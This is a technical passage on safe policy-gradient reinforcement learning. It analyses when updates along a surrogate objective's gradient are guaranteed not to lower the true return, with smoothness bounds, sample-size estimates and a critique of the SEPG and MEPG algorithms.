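Liang and colleagues compare the update with the current gradient, entry by entry, and set to zero every entry where the signs disagree. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) presents a related method, which treats negative alignment between the momentum and the current gradient as a sign of a destabilising update and uses that alignment to control how much each block of parameters changes. Both methods use the gradient of whatever objective the system is training on. If that objective is a surrogate, they help to ensure that S improves but don't protect J. In the Adam example, the update (1, −1) has the same signs as the surrogate's gradient (8, −5), so the method of Liang and colleagues leaves its direction unchanged and λ stays at −0.71.

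To get the right sign, the designer can compute a trial update with the optimiser, subtract the old parameters from the new ones, and project ∇J onto the difference. This difference includes any weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero regardless of either gradient. If λ is negative, lowering the learning rate does not help, because it shortens the update without changing its direction.

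### Is monotonic improvement too strict?

Under C = 0, a negative λ rules out the update. One objection is that some losses are worth taking, because a better peak may lie across a valley that a system cannot cross if it takes small steps and never accepts a loss. Du and colleagues make a related point about auxiliary tasks: a negative cosine at one step does not show that the main task will fail to converge, or even that it will converge more slowly than without the auxiliary task.

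In practice, the objection is weaker than it looks, because the system can still learn without following the surrogate. If λ is negative, ∇J cannot be zero, so the system can improve J by following ∇J itself. Unless the two gradients are exactly opposed, some directions also improve both objectives. The objection matters only where following ∇J is very slow or leads to an inferior peak. Papini reviews work by Bhandari and Russo that gives conditions under which every local peak of the return is also a global one. A standard problem in which a linear controller steers a linear system meets these conditions, so learning there does not require crossing a valley. However, most results of this kind cover only fairly simple problems and may not hold for a large neural network.

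Exploration is the best reason to permit a loss, because requiring monotonic improvement can block the wider bell curve that the far-sighted objective of Papini and colleagues is meant to produce. In their Cart-Pole runs with a permitted loss, the width first shrank and later grew again. However, Papini cites theoretical work by Garcelon and colleagues, on problems with a finite number of states, which found that requirements limiting losses do not necessarily prevent efficient exploration.

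Du and colleagues studied a case in which the conflict persisted. They trained an image classifier to recognise one class of object, with recognising a second class as the auxiliary task. For unrelated pairs, such as traffic lights and rock pythons, the cosine between the two gradients was mostly negative. Training on both tasks at a constant, equal weight gave lower main-task accuracy than training on the main task alone. The gap lasted throughout the run, so the early losses led to no later gain. This is only indirect evidence about following a surrogate, because each update also included the main task's gradient and may often have had a positive λ.

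*Cautious Optimizers* offers some evidence that a strict rule need not slow training. Its rule blocks any parameter update that goes against the current gradient, and Liang and colleagues report that it speeds up the training of language models and image classifiers. They warn that their theory compares only single steps. After the first step, the optimisers with and without the rule have different parameter values, and it is easy to construct problems in which either one does better.

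In a simulator, a temporary fall in return wastes only computing time, so there is little reason to insist on C = 0. Papini and colleagues' case for monotonic improvement applies to systems that have to learn while in use, when people have to live with the worse policies.

Suppose that a warehouse robot learns while it works. Crossing a valley lowers its return by an average of 20 per shift for 50 shifts, and afterwards it earns 5 more per shift than before. The robot loses 1,000 in total during the crossing and needs another 200 shifts to make that up. The crossing might be worthwhile if the robot will work for years, but it would be a mistake if the warehouse changes its layout every few months.

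The owner also needs some reason to believe that the return will eventually recover and reach a higher peak. While the return is falling, λ is negative whether the surrogate leads to that peak or keeps lowering the return. The far-sighted exploration objective provides some reason, because it approximates the return after one further update, and the owner can soon check whether the return improves. A proxy reward that ranks a worse output above a better one, as in a later example with three outputs, provides no such reason.

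## Finding a bound on the curvature of the return

With C = 0 and a positive λ, the longest safe step is 2λ/L and the best guaranteed gain is λ²/(2L), so doubling L halves both. The examples so far have assumed a value for L, but the guarantee fails if that value is too small, and the steps are needlessly short if it is too large.

We cannot calculate the curvature of J directly, because it depends on how the environment responds to every action, but we can find an upper bound by studying the policy alone. Suppose a controller receives a reward of 1 for any action above zero and 0 otherwise. If it always takes the same action, its return jumps when that action crosses zero. If it instead draws its actions from a bell curve, shifting the curve gradually changes the chance of a positive action, so the return also changes gradually.

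### Smoothing policies

In 2019, Papini and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for L. It uses log π(a | s), the log-probability of an action, from the policy gradient formula. They call a class of policies smoothing if three constants exist:

- ψ is an upper bound on the average length of the gradient of log π.
- κ is an upper bound on the average squared length of that gradient.
- ξ is an upper bound on the average size of the matrix of second derivatives of log π.

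Each average is over the actions that the policy would choose in a given state, and the bounds must hold for every state and every θ. Averaging is important for bell-curve policies, because a very unlikely action can have an arbitrarily large gradient. The smoothness constant is then

L = Rmax/(1−γ)² × (2γψ²/(1−γ) + κ + ξ)

where Rmax is the largest possible reward for one time step, ignoring its sign. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count: a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ to the power t. These weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so the return cannot exceed Rmax/(1−γ).

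The terms with κ and ξ cover the direct effect of θ on the choice of each action. The total reward that follows an action is at most Rmax/(1−γ), and summing the effect over the steps of an episode gives another factor of 1/(1−γ). The term with ψ arises because θ also changes later actions, and therefore the value of the current action. This effect builds up over the rest of the episode, which adds a third factor of 1/(1−γ).

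We can check the formula on the earlier policy that picks action A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and earns 1 for A and 0 for B. An episode has one step, so γ = 0 and the ψ term vanishes. Both κ and ξ are 1/4, which gives L = 0.5. J is just the probability of picking A, and its second derivative never exceeds about 0.096. The formula is therefore valid but five times too large, partly because it adds two effects that have opposite signs here. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward would halve Rmax, and with it L, without changing the gradient. (This trick requires all episodes to have the same length.)

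### What the formula gives in practice

"Gaussian policy" is the usual name for a bell-curve controller. In the simplest version, the width σ is fixed and the centre is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that describe the state. The parameters θ are the weights. If the vector of features is never longer than M, the constants are

ψ = 2M/(σ√(2π)),  κ = ξ = M²/σ²

A softmax policy chooses from a finite list of actions. It gives each action a score, divides the scores by a temperature σ, and makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the results. A higher temperature makes the choice more random, much as a wider bell curve does. Papini and colleagues obtain ψ = 2M/σ, κ = 4M²/σ² and ξ = 2M²/σ².

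With Rmax = 1, M = 1, γ = 0.99 and σ = 1, the bracket in the formula for the Gaussian policy is 126 + 1 + 1 = 128, and multiplying by 1/(1−γ)² = 10,000 gives an L of about 1.28 million. The return cannot exceed 100. If the true gradient has length 10 and the update follows it exactly, the best guaranteed gain is 10²/(2 × 1.28 million), or about 0.00004. At that rate, it would take more than two million updates to raise the return from 0 to 100. The bound is worse for the softmax policy, with an L of about 8 million.

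Almost all of the 128 comes from the ψ term, and this term turns out to be unnecessary. Since 2021 a tighter constant has been available:

L = Rmax (κ + ξ)/(1−γ)²

To see why it works, consider the reward at the nth step, which can depend on n choices of action. Its second derivative involves the squared length of a sum of n gradients of log π, one for each choice. Each of these gradients averages zero whatever happened before it, because the probabilities of the actions must always add up to 1. The products of gradients from different steps therefore cancel on average, and the sum has an average squared length of at most nκ. Without the cancellation, the limit would be n²κ. The second derivatives of log π add at most nξ. Weighting each step by its discount and adding up gives 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … = 1/(1−γ)², which is the factor in the formula. (Papini and colleagues use the same cancellation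 to limit the noise in gradient estimates, but not to bound L.)

For the Gaussian policy in the example, L falls from 1.28 million to 20,000 and the guaranteed gain rises to 0.0025. The steps become 64 times longer with no loss of safety. However, *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends the smoothness result to policies that carry an internal state from one step to the next, still uses the older formula for the constant, with ψ² = κ. A designer who takes L from a recent paper should therefore check for a factor of (1−γ)³ in the denominator.

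The softmax constants can also be improved. The gradient of log π is the chosen action's features minus their average, divided by the temperature. Its average squared length is therefore a variance, which cannot exceed M²/σ². The same limit applies to ξ, so the tighter L is also 20,000 for the softmax policy.

Both formulas grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so they give no bound for designers who care about the undiscounted total reward. If episodes last at most n steps, the sum above stops at n, and n(n+1)/2 replaces 1/(1−γ)². For 1,000 steps and κ = ξ = 1, L is about a million. This doesn't work for tasks that never end, but *On the Global Convergence of Policy Gradient in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the average reward per step is also a smooth function of the policy. Its performance bounds use a measure of the environment's complexity in place of the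 discount factor.

### When the policy becomes less random

For a Gaussian policy, L is proportional to 1/σ². Reducing the width σ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies L by 100, and L grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic. A better proof could not remove this growth, because the curvature of the return can itself grow as 1/σ². In the example where actions above zero earn 1, the return gets closer to a sudden jump as σ shrinks, and its maximum curvature is about 0.24/σ². Many rewards produce less curvature, but L has to cover the worst reward function within the limit Rmax.

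This is a problem for a system that learns its own width, because the constants must hold for all parameter values and no finite L does. One fix is to forbid widths below some minimum. Papini and colleagues reject this in their 2020 paper because it would make the steps unnecessarily short and prevent the policy from ever becoming deterministic. With a minimum of 0.1, the steps at σ = 1 would be 100 times shorter than they need to be.

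Instead, they update the centre and the width in turn, holding one fixed while they change the other. During the centre update, σ is fixed, so L is finite and the algorithm can compute it from the current σ. The width parameter is the logarithm of σ, so increasing it by 0.1 widens the curve by about 10%, whether the curve is broad or narrow. The constants for the width therefore do not depend on σ: ψ is about 0.97, and κ and ξ are both 2. In the worked case, these constants give a separate smoothness constant of about 1.9 million, or 40,000 by the tighter formula.

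| Update, with Rmax = M = 1 and γ = 0.99 | L, older formula | L, tighter formula |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, σ = 1 | 1.28 million | 20,000 |
| Centre, σ = 0.1 | 128 million | 2 million |
| Width, any σ | 1.9 million | 40,000 |

Theorem 4.3 then applies to each update separately. The centre still moves slowly once the curve is narrow, because the safe step for a given gradient shrinks with σ². This is also where the σ² in their far-sighted surrogate comes from.

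### Deep networks

All these constants assume fixed features. A deep network learns its features, so the constants may not exist for it. Suppose a small network sets the centre of the bell curve to w₁w₂ times a single feature, where w₁ and w₂ are both parameters. If the feature and σ are both 1, the average squared length of the gradient of log π is w₁² + w₂². This has no upper limit, so no κ holds for all parameters.

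The same example shows that curvature depends on the weights themselves as well as on how the policy behaves. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) produce the same actions, but w₁² + w₂² is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Keeping the weights within fixed limits would restore a finite L, but for a large network that L would probably be far too big to use.

Many networks also contain units whose slope changes abruptly when their input crosses zero, so log π does not have second derivatives everywhere. *Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods in Weakly Smooth Settings* (2021) uses a weaker condition, which bounds the change in ∇J by powers of the distance, with exponents that can be less than one. The argument behind Theorem 4.3 still works under this condition, so a positive λ still guarantees that some forward step is safe, but the steps are shorter. If the gradient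 can change by up to 10√s over a distance s, then J changes by at least λs − (20/3)s^1.5. With λ = 0.5, the longest monotonic step is about 0.0056, compared with 0.1 under ordinary smoothness with L = 10.

Measurements of real networks suggest that smoothness is at best a weak guide to how large an update can safely be. At the cliffs that Sullivan and colleagues found, the slope of the return changes a great deal over a short distance. They measured J only at separate points, so their plots cannot show whether it jumps there, but a smooth J would need a very large L to fit such a drop. They also varied the network's depth from 2 to 16 layers on three control tasks. As the network got deeper, the peak in the return became sharper, the highest return in the plot fell, or both.

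Sullivan and colleagues also tested PPO, a popular algorithm that discourages large changes in the probabilities of actions. Over eight combinations of settings, A2C always lost return at the cliffs, by between 0.3% and 8.5%, whereas PPO's return there never changed by more than 0.2%. Away from the cliffs, PPO gained at most 0.4%, while A2C usually gained much more. PPO may therefore have avoided the cliffs by hardly moving, though the results might also mean that limiting the change in behaviour is a better safeguard than limiting the distance in parameter space.

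### Estimating the curvature

Papini and colleagues suggest replacing their theoretical bounds with estimates. One way is to estimate ∇J at the current parameters and again a short distance s along the update. Dividing the change in slope along the update by s gives a local estimate of the curvature, which can replace L in the formula. The derivation of the safe step uses only the slope along the update, so we don't need to know how J curves in other directions. Measuring along random directions instead would be a mistake, because Sullivan and colleagues found that returns often change much faster along the gradient.

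The estimate does not bound the curvature further along. Suppose J = sin θ and the system is at θ = 0, where the slope is 1. At a distance of 0.5 the slope is 0.88, which gives an estimated L of about 0.24. The step with the best apparent guarantee is then 1/L, or about 4.1, which lowers the return from 0 to −0.81. The true L is 1, and the corresponding step of 1 would have raised the return to 0.84. A cautious designer could limit the step to the distance at which the slope was measured, but J might still drop sharply between the two points.

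Noise makes the estimate worse, particularly when the two points are close together. If each slope could be wrong by 0.1 and the points are 0.01 apart, the estimate of L could be wrong by 20. Moving the points further apart reduces this error but makes the estimate less local. The worst-case guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that the estimated L is at least as large as the curvature along the whole step.

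### Backtracking

Backtracking avoids the need for L. The system tries a long step, measures the return of the new policy and keeps the step if the change is at least C. Otherwise, it restores the old policy, halves the step and tries again. In a simulator this is probably the most sensible method, because it can find long steps that a worst-case L would rule out.

On real equipment, the system has to run a policy to measure its return. If a trial policy sends a robot over a cliff, the robot has already suffered the loss that the requirement was meant to prevent, even if the system then rejects the policy. Backtracking therefore limits the loss from policies that the system keeps, but not from those it tries and rejects. Papini and colleagues (2019) mention that one could estimate the new policy's return from the old policy's episodes, but warn that this adds considerable noise.

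Measuring the return accurately also takes many episodes. On Cart-Pole, Sullivan and colleagues found that the return of a single episode typically varied by about 38% of its average. Detecting a 1% loss at two standard errors would therefore take roughly 11,000 episodes from each of the two policies. On the Atari game Breakout, where the variation was about 119%, it would take more than 110,000 from each. Testing several step lengths raises the chance of accepting a bad one. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad step, five independent tests have a 23% chance of passing at least one.

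Backtracking works particularly badly when λ is negative and C = 0. Every sufficiently short forward step then lowers the return, so halving the step cannot make it safe. Halving only shrinks the drop in return until the test can no longer detect it and accepts the step by chance. The system could lose a little return this way at every update, so a designer who backtracks still needs to know the sign of λ.

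## Estimating the projection from samples

A designer who wants to know λ has to estimate ∇J from a batch of episodes. Papini and colleagues assume that the estimate, written ∇̂J, comes with an error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖∇̂J − ∇J‖ ≤ ε/√N

Here N is the number of episodes in the batch, δ is the risk of failure that the designer accepts, and ε is a constant that grows as δ shrinks. Quadrupling N halves the possible error. The bound assumes that errors average out over many episodes, but more data will not remove a systematic bias in the estimate.

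### Why only the true gradient needs an error bound

The system also has to estimate ∇S, and the estimate may be poor. This does not weaken the guarantee, because the theorem holds for any update direction. The designer can take x to be the *estimate* of ∇S, which is the direction in which the parameters move. That vector is known exactly, so the only unknown is the slope of the true return along it.

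Let u = x/‖x‖, as before. The estimated projection is λ̂ = ⟨∇̂J, u⟩ and the true one is λ = ⟨∇J, u⟩. They differ by the inner product of the error with u. Since u has length 1, this difference cannot exceed the length of the error, and therefore

λ ≥ λ̂ − ε/√N

Putting this lower limit into the smoothness bound gives

J(new) − J(old) ≥ (λ̂ − ε/√N)s − Ls²/2

The formula for the longest safe step carries over, with λ̂ − ε/√N in place of λ.

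A poor estimate of ∇S can still make the update worse. In the earlier example with ∇J = (3, 4), ∇S = (8, 6) and L = 2, λ was 4.8 and the best guaranteed gain was 5.76. If noise turns the estimate of ∇S into (10, 0), λ along the new direction is 3 and the best guaranteed gain falls to 2.25. A designer who projects ∇J onto (10, 0) will find the smaller λ and choose the step accordingly.

Papini points out that a 2013 guarantee by Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta applies to a move along the exact ∇J, but any real algorithm moves along an estimate of it.

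### How many episodes a surrogate needs

Under C = 0, the bound allows a forward step only if λ̂ − ε/√N is positive, which means

N > ε²/λ̂²

Because λ = ‖∇J‖ cos φ, a poorly aligned surrogate needs far more data. Suppose ‖∇J‖ = 1, ε = 10 and the estimates are accurate. A surrogate with a cosine of 1 then needs more than 100 episodes, one with a cosine of 0.5 needs more than 400, and one with a cosine of 0.1 needs more than 10,000.

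A batch only just above the threshold permits only a tiny step. To choose N sensibly, we can look at the best guaranteed gain per episode, which is (λ̂ − ε/√N)²/(2L) divided by N. This is greatest at

N = 4ε²/λ̂²

where the possible error is half of λ̂. The step with the best guarantee is then half as long as it would be with an exact gradient, and its guaranteed gain is λ̂²/(8L), a quarter as large. Papini derives these values for updates along ∇̂J itself, and the same algebra works for a surrogate.

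Dividing the guaranteed gain by the number of episodes gives λ̂⁴/(32Lε²). The guaranteed gain per episode is therefore proportional to the fourth power of the cosine, whereas with exact gradients the guaranteed gain was proportional to its square. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 needs 40,000 episodes per update, compared with 400 at a cosine of 1, and the guaranteed gain per update is a hundredth as large, so the same guaranteed progress takes 10,000 times as much data. A cosine of 0.5 takes 16 times as much.

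Choosing N is circular because N depends on λ̂, and λ̂ depends on the batch. Papini and colleagues choose the step size and the batch size together in an algorithm called Safe Policy Gradient (SPG). SPG follows ∇̂J and collects one episode at a time until the batch is large enough for the current estimate. Noise can by chance end the collection too early, and Papini notes that a more rigorous analysis would have to deal with this. Another option is to use one batch to choose the size of the next.

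If the batch is too small, Papini and colleagues suggest collecting more episodes or stopping. They say this typically happens near a stationary point, where ∇J is close to zero and little improvement is possible. This advice is reasonable for their algorithm, which applies the surrogate to a single parameter, so the cosine is always 1 or −1. With thousands of parameters, λ̂ can also be tiny because the surrogate is unrelated to the true return. Stopping would then be a mistake, because ∇J may still be large.

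### Where ε comes from

One way to obtain ε is to bound the variance of the gradient estimate and apply Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can stray far from its average. For the GPOMDP estimator, Papini obtains

ε = Rmax √( κ / (δ(1−γ)³) )

or slightly less when episodes are short. The constants are the ones that appear in the formula for L.

In the earlier worked case, with Rmax = κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, a failure probability of δ = 0.2 gives an ε of about 2,236. If the update follows a true gradient of length 10, any forward step needs more than 50,000 episodes, and the most efficient batch has 200,000. Even with the tighter L of 20,000, a batch of that size guarantees a gain of only about 0.0006, on a task where the return can be as high as 100.

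These are worst-case figures, but the algorithm that relies on them is also slow in practice. When Papini ran SPG on a one-dimensional control task with ten-step episodes, it used batches on the order of 10,000 episodes and converged very slowly. A variant that estimated the noise from the data and assumed that the average gradient is normally distributed used smaller batches early in learning and converged in a reasonable time.

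Papini calls this variant "semi-safe" because the bell-curve assumption is only justified for large batches. The assumption is weakest when rare events matter. If a robot breaks its arm in one episode out of a thousand, a batch of 270 episodes has a 76% chance of containing no broken arm. The estimated gradient will then be too favourable and the estimated noise too low. The Chebyshev version avoids this problem because it uses the largest possible reward instead of the rewards in the batch.

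### Testing one number on a fresh batch

The theorem requires a bound only on λ, a single number, so the designer need not bound the error of the whole gradient. The designer can use one batch to choose the update direction u, hold u fixed, and then estimate λ from a fresh batch produced by the same policy. For each new episode, the program multiplies the total reward by the rate at which the log-probability of the policy's choices changes along u. GPOMDP credits can replace the total reward. The average of these products is λ̂, and an ordinary confidence limit for an average gives a lower limit for λ.

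Estimating only the projection can take far fewer episodes than estimating the whole gradient. The table shows roughly how many episodes are needed for the error to fall below λ with 95% confidence, assuming that the true λ is 0.1 and the noise from a single episode has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The middle column uses Papini's bell-curve region for the whole gradient.

| Parameters | Whole gradient | One number, fresh batch |
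|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 270 |
| 100 | 12,500 | 270 |
| 10,000 | 1.03 million | 270 |

The error in the whole gradient combines small errors in every parameter, and almost all of it is perpendicular to the update, so it does not affect λ. The region also requires more episodes than there are parameters, so it cannot be used for a large network.

The second batch must be fresh because noise that affected the choice of direction will also inflate the estimate of λ. Suppose J is at a peak, so the true gradient is zero, and the system estimates the gradient for 10,000 parameters from 100 episodes. Each entry of ∇̂J is off by about 0.1, so the vector has a length of about 10. If the system tests the direction of ∇̂J on the same episodes, λ̂ will be about 10. On a fresh batch of 100 episodes, λ̂ will usually be within 0.2 of the true value of zero.

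The whole-gradient bound avoids this problem because it covers every direction at once, including directions chosen after looking at the data. This is also why it needs so many samples. The problem remains when the surrogate includes J as one of its terms, as many exploration objectives do, because the estimate of ∇S then contains the noise in ∇̂J.

For most systems with more than a few parameters, the fresh batch is well worth collecting. But if a surrogate repeatedly produces directions with λ just below zero, a test at 95% confidence will still pass about one in twenty of them. Trying many directions on the same fresh batch and keeping the best one would bring back the original bias.

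### A negative estimate with a permitted loss

If λ̂ is negative and C = 0, the longest safe forward step is zero and the sampling error makes no difference. With a permitted loss, some forward step is safe, and the designer has to allow for the worst case. The true λ could be as low as

λ̂ − ε/√N = −(|λ̂| + ε/√N)

so the error *adds* to the size of the negative slope. Writing w for |λ̂| + ε/√N, the longest safe step is

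s = (√(w² + 2L|C|) − w) / L

This differs from the step that Papini and colleagues print in the main text of the 2020 paper. Their formula keeps the sign of λ̂ but replaces |λ| with |λ̂| − ε/√N. When λ̂ is positive, this is the worst case, and the two formulas agree. When λ̂ is negative, it is the best case. The table compares the two steps for λ̂ = −0.5, ε = 10, L = 10 and C = −0.1:

| Episodes N | Possible error | Worst-case step | Step as printed in 2020 |
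|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.447 | 0.075 | 0.136 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 0.088 | 0.115 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.107 |
| Exact gradient | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

As the data improve, the worst-case step gets longer, as it should, but the printed step gets shorter, so a system with less data would follow a harmful surrogate further. With 2,500 episodes, the printed step could cause a loss of 0.123 even if the estimate of λ were exactly right, and 0.146 if the true λ were −0.7. Both exceed the permitted loss of 0.1.

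In the dissertation, Papini subtracts the error from the signed λ̂, which gives the worst-case step, and proves the result. The 2020 version may just have a misplaced absolute value, but the dissertation's formula is the one to implement. The difference cannot have affected the paper's runs with C = 0, or its Cart-Pole runs, which ignored the sampling error. It could have affected only the run with a floor under the return, and only if the code followed the printed formula.

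The dissertation treats λ̂ = 0 as a special case and gives a step of √(2|C|/L) for a batch of any size. This ignores the possibility that the true λ is as low as −ε/√N. With the numbers above and 2,500 episodes, the special case gives a step of 0.141, whereas the worst case allows only 0.123. The difference hardly matters in practice because an estimate is almost never exactly zero, and using λ̂ − ε/√N throughout avoids the special case.

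When some loss is permitted, there is no minimum batch size for taking a step. A small batch makes the worst-case λ very negative, but a small enough forward step still keeps the loss within the limit. The designer needs N > ε²/λ̂² only to be confident about the sign of λ, or to take any step when no loss is permitted (C = 0).

### A surrogate that keeps exploration alive

Papini and colleagues developed this for one surrogate, the far-sighted objective for the width σ of a Gaussian controller. The width of such a controller often changes during training, but *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity* (2025) notes that proofs that policy gradient methods converge typically assume a fixed level of exploration.

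The surrogate, S = J + ασ²‖∇ᵤJ‖, adds to the current return the gain expected from the next update to the centre of the curve, which moves the centre's parameters a distance of ασ² along ∇ᵤJ. If ω is the logarithm of σ, differentiating S with respect to ω produces three terms:

∇ω S = ∇ω J + 2ασ²‖∇ᵤJ‖ + ασ² ∇ω‖∇ᵤJ‖

The first term is the immediate effect of the width on the return, and it usually favours a narrower curve. The second is never negative. It favours a wider curve because that makes the next step longer, and it is largest when moving the centre can still raise the return a lot. The third favours widths at which the return slopes more steeply. Papini and colleagues describe this as a way to escape local peaks.

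For example, take α = 0.1, σ = 1 and ∇ω J = −2, and suppose the third term is zero. Early in training, ‖∇ᵤJ‖ might be 15. The second term is then 3 and ∇ω S is +1, so following the surrogate widens the curve, which increases exploration. This lowers the true return at a rate of 2 per unit of ω, so λ is −2. Later, when the centre is close to its best setting, ‖∇ᵤJ‖ might be 5. The second term is then 1 and ∇ω S is −1, so following the surrogate narrows the curve. This raises the true return, and λ is +2.

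### MEPG: following the surrogate without a guarantee

MEPG (Meta-Exploring Policy Gradient) is the simpler of the paper's two algorithms. At each iteration it collects a batch, estimates the three terms, and updates the width and the centre. It divides each gradient by its length, so the centre always moves by ασ² and ω moves up or down by a fixed amount, η. The algorithm does not check λ or limit the loss.

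MEPG produced the first Cart-Pole results described earlier, which Papini and colleagues averaged over ten runs with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Papini explains that a controller that explores too little can get stuck on this task, for instance by keeping the pole upright while the cart leaves its permitted area. MEPG succeeded from a starting width of either 5 or 0.5, but when the width was fixed, 5 was too wide for optimal performance and 0.5 was too narrow to explore properly. Papini and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, a common addition to the reward that rewards the policy for being random. It stopped the width from collapsing, but the results were not significantly better than with a fixed width.

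According to the dissertation, a grid search for MEPG chose α = 0.1 and η = 0.01 for the wide start, and values ten times larger for the narrow one. The researchers tuned the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show that MEPG works from any starting width without retuning. They call it a proof of concept and still regard the entropy bonus as the natural choice for most applications because it is simpler.

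Noise in the estimate of ∇ω S contributes to the oscillations in MEPG's return, and the fixed step probably does too. If ω always moves by η, it cannot settle at a peak of the surrogate, even with exact gradients.

### SEPG: the same surrogate with guaranteed steps

SEPG (Stably Exploring Policy Gradient) replaces MEPG's fixed steps with the longest safe ones. It alternates between updating the centre along ∇̂ᵤJ and the width along the estimate of ∇ω S, collecting a fresh batch before each update. Because the width is a single parameter, testing one number takes no fewer samples than bounding the whole width gradient, apart from the small difference in the first row of the table above.

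Requiring zero loss (C = 0) severely restricts what the surrogate can do. SEPG cannot move the width when λ is negative. When λ is positive, the surrogate and the true return increase in the same direction, and with only one parameter the safe step is the same as the step from following ∇ω J. The surrogate can therefore only block changes that the true gradient would make, usually by stopping the curve from narrowing too soon. To widen the curve even when this lowers the return, as MEPG does, SEPG needs a permitted loss.

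The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ *at each update*. The experiments used δ = 0.2 and N = 500 on a one-dimensional linear-quadratic task. In this task, a controller steers a simple linear system and is penalised by an amount that grows with the square of its error. The plots cover 500,000 episodes, or about 1,000 updates. On average, up to 200 of these updates could break the requirement without contradicting the theorem.

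To be 95% confident that all 1,000 updates meet the requirement, a designer could divide the 5% risk equally among them, so that δ = 0.00005 for each. With Chebyshev's inequality, the designer then needs 4,000 times as many episodes. With the one-number test and a bell-curve assumption, the designer needs only about 21 times as many, though that assumption is least reliable for such small probabilities.

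On this task, Papini and colleagues compared SEPG with the adaptive-step method from Pirotta and colleagues (2013), averaging over ten runs. SEPG started with a width of 1 and earned higher returns by gradually reducing it, while the older method had no safe way to change the width. This shows that learning the width helps, but it's weak evidence for the surrogate. On a task where reducing the width immediately raises returns, following ∇ω J with safe steps might have done just as well, and the paper does not report that comparison.

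### What the Cart-Pole runs guarantee

Cart-Pole was the harder test, because the oscillations of MEPG gave SEPG something to fix. As described earlier, SEPG learned in a reasonable time only with a permitted loss of 1,000 per update, which is no real limit on this task. (The researchers averaged over five runs for each setting.)

The tighter settings, 10 and 100, may also have guaranteed less than they seem to. The plots show undiscounted returns, but the theorem limits the loss in discounted returns, which are smaller. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the maximum discounted return would be just under 100. Permitting a loss of 100 would then guarantee nothing, just like permitting a loss of 1,000, and a permitted loss of 10 would be about a tenth of the maximum.

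The paper describes ignoring the sampling error in these runs as setting δ = 1. A guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ then holds with probability at least zero, so even the run with a permitted loss of 10 had no formal guarantee. It would have had one only if its estimates of ∇J had been exact.

With such large permitted losses, λ has almost no influence on the step either. In the worked case, whose constants may differ from Cart-Pole's, the older formula gives an L of about 1.9 million for the width. With a permitted loss of 10, the longest safe step in ω is then 0.0033 if λ is +100 and 0.0032 if λ is −100. Reversing the sign of λ shortens the step by only 3%, even though a slope of 100 is steep for a return that cannot exceed 100. With a permitted loss of 1,000, the step is about 0.032 in both cases.

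In effect, SEPG then moves the width by a nearly constant amount in the direction that increases the surrogate, much as MEPG does. A comparison with MEPG at smaller values of α and η would have been more useful, since these might have damped the oscillations just as well.

Papini ran such a comparison, without a surrogate, on a three-dimensional linear-quadratic task. Ordinary gradient ascent oscillated with a step size of 1.3, but with a step size of 0.13 and batches of 100 episodes it improved steadily and much faster than the semi-safe algorithm. On real equipment, though, finding the smaller step size by trial and error could mean running policies whose returns oscillate.

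## Changing the update when the two gradients conflict

When λ is negative, short steps along ∇S lower the true return, but other updates can still raise both objectives. To find one, divide each gradient by its length and add the results:

x = ∇J/‖∇J‖ + ∇S/‖∇S‖

If φ is the angle between the gradients, the inner product of x with ∇J is ‖∇J‖(1 + cos φ), and its inner product with ∇S is ‖∇S‖(1 + cos φ). Both are positive unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so a short enough step along x raises J and S together.

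This section uses the earlier pair ∇J = (3, 4) and ∇S = (6, −8) as its example. The gradients have lengths 5 and 10, their inner product is −14, and the angle between them is about 106 degrees. Following ∇S raises S at a rate of 10 per unit of distance and lowers J at a rate of 1.4. The sum of the unit vectors along the two gradients is (1.2, 0). Moving in that direction increases only the first parameter, and it raises J at a rate of 3 and S at a rate of 6.

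If the gradients are exactly opposed, every direction that slopes upwards for one objective slopes downwards for the other. This is always the case when the gradients conflict over a single parameter, such as the width of a bell curve. With more parameters, the designer can change the update in several ways, and Theorem 4.3 applies to each once λ is computed for the new update.

### Dropping the surrogate

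The simplest response is to follow ∇J for that one update. In the example, J then rises at a rate of 5 and S falls at a rate of 2.8.

Du and colleagues introduced this rule in 2018 for auxiliary tasks. The update follows ∇J + ∇S if the cosine between the two gradients is zero or positive, and ∇J alone if it is negative. A weighted version multiplies ∇S by the cosine when it is positive.

The convergence proof uses the inner product of ∇J with the update. This equals ‖∇J‖² plus a term that is never negative, so it can be zero only where ∇J is zero. With small enough steps, the system therefore converges to such a point. The point is called a local optimum in the proposition, but the proof doesn't rule out a saddle point. The proof holds even if the second vector is not the gradient of any function.

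Du and colleagues note that this guarantee does not cover the speed of learning. In their counterexample, the main objective has a nearly flat region and the auxiliary task pulls the parameters into it. Every update still improves the main objective, but learning takes longer than it would without the auxiliary task.

In the ImageNet experiments described earlier, the rule at first gave faster learning than training on the main task alone when the two classes were similar, such as trimarans and catamarans, and then matched joint training. For unrelated classes, it eventually recovered the accuracy of training on the main task alone, but took about 15,000 steps to block the harmful task. Du and colleagues attribute this delay partly to noise in the estimated cosine. The rule can evidently limit lasting damage, but it is a poor test of whether an individual update is safe.

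The rule also does not always recover all the accuracy lost by adding the auxiliary task. When the main task was to recognise handwritten digits and the auxiliary task used the same digits rotated by 135 degrees, the average error was 2.11% for the main task alone, 2.50% for joint training and 2.37% with the rule.

In another experiment, researchers trained a teacher policy in small grid worlds and then removed the largest rewards from those worlds, so the teacher's advice was only partly useful. After 10,000 steps, a learner averaged slightly over 1 point whether it used the policy gradient alone or always added the teacher's gradient. With the cosine rule, it averaged about 3. But when the teacher was perfect, the rule did worse than always adding the teacher's gradient, because noise made it discard useful gradients.

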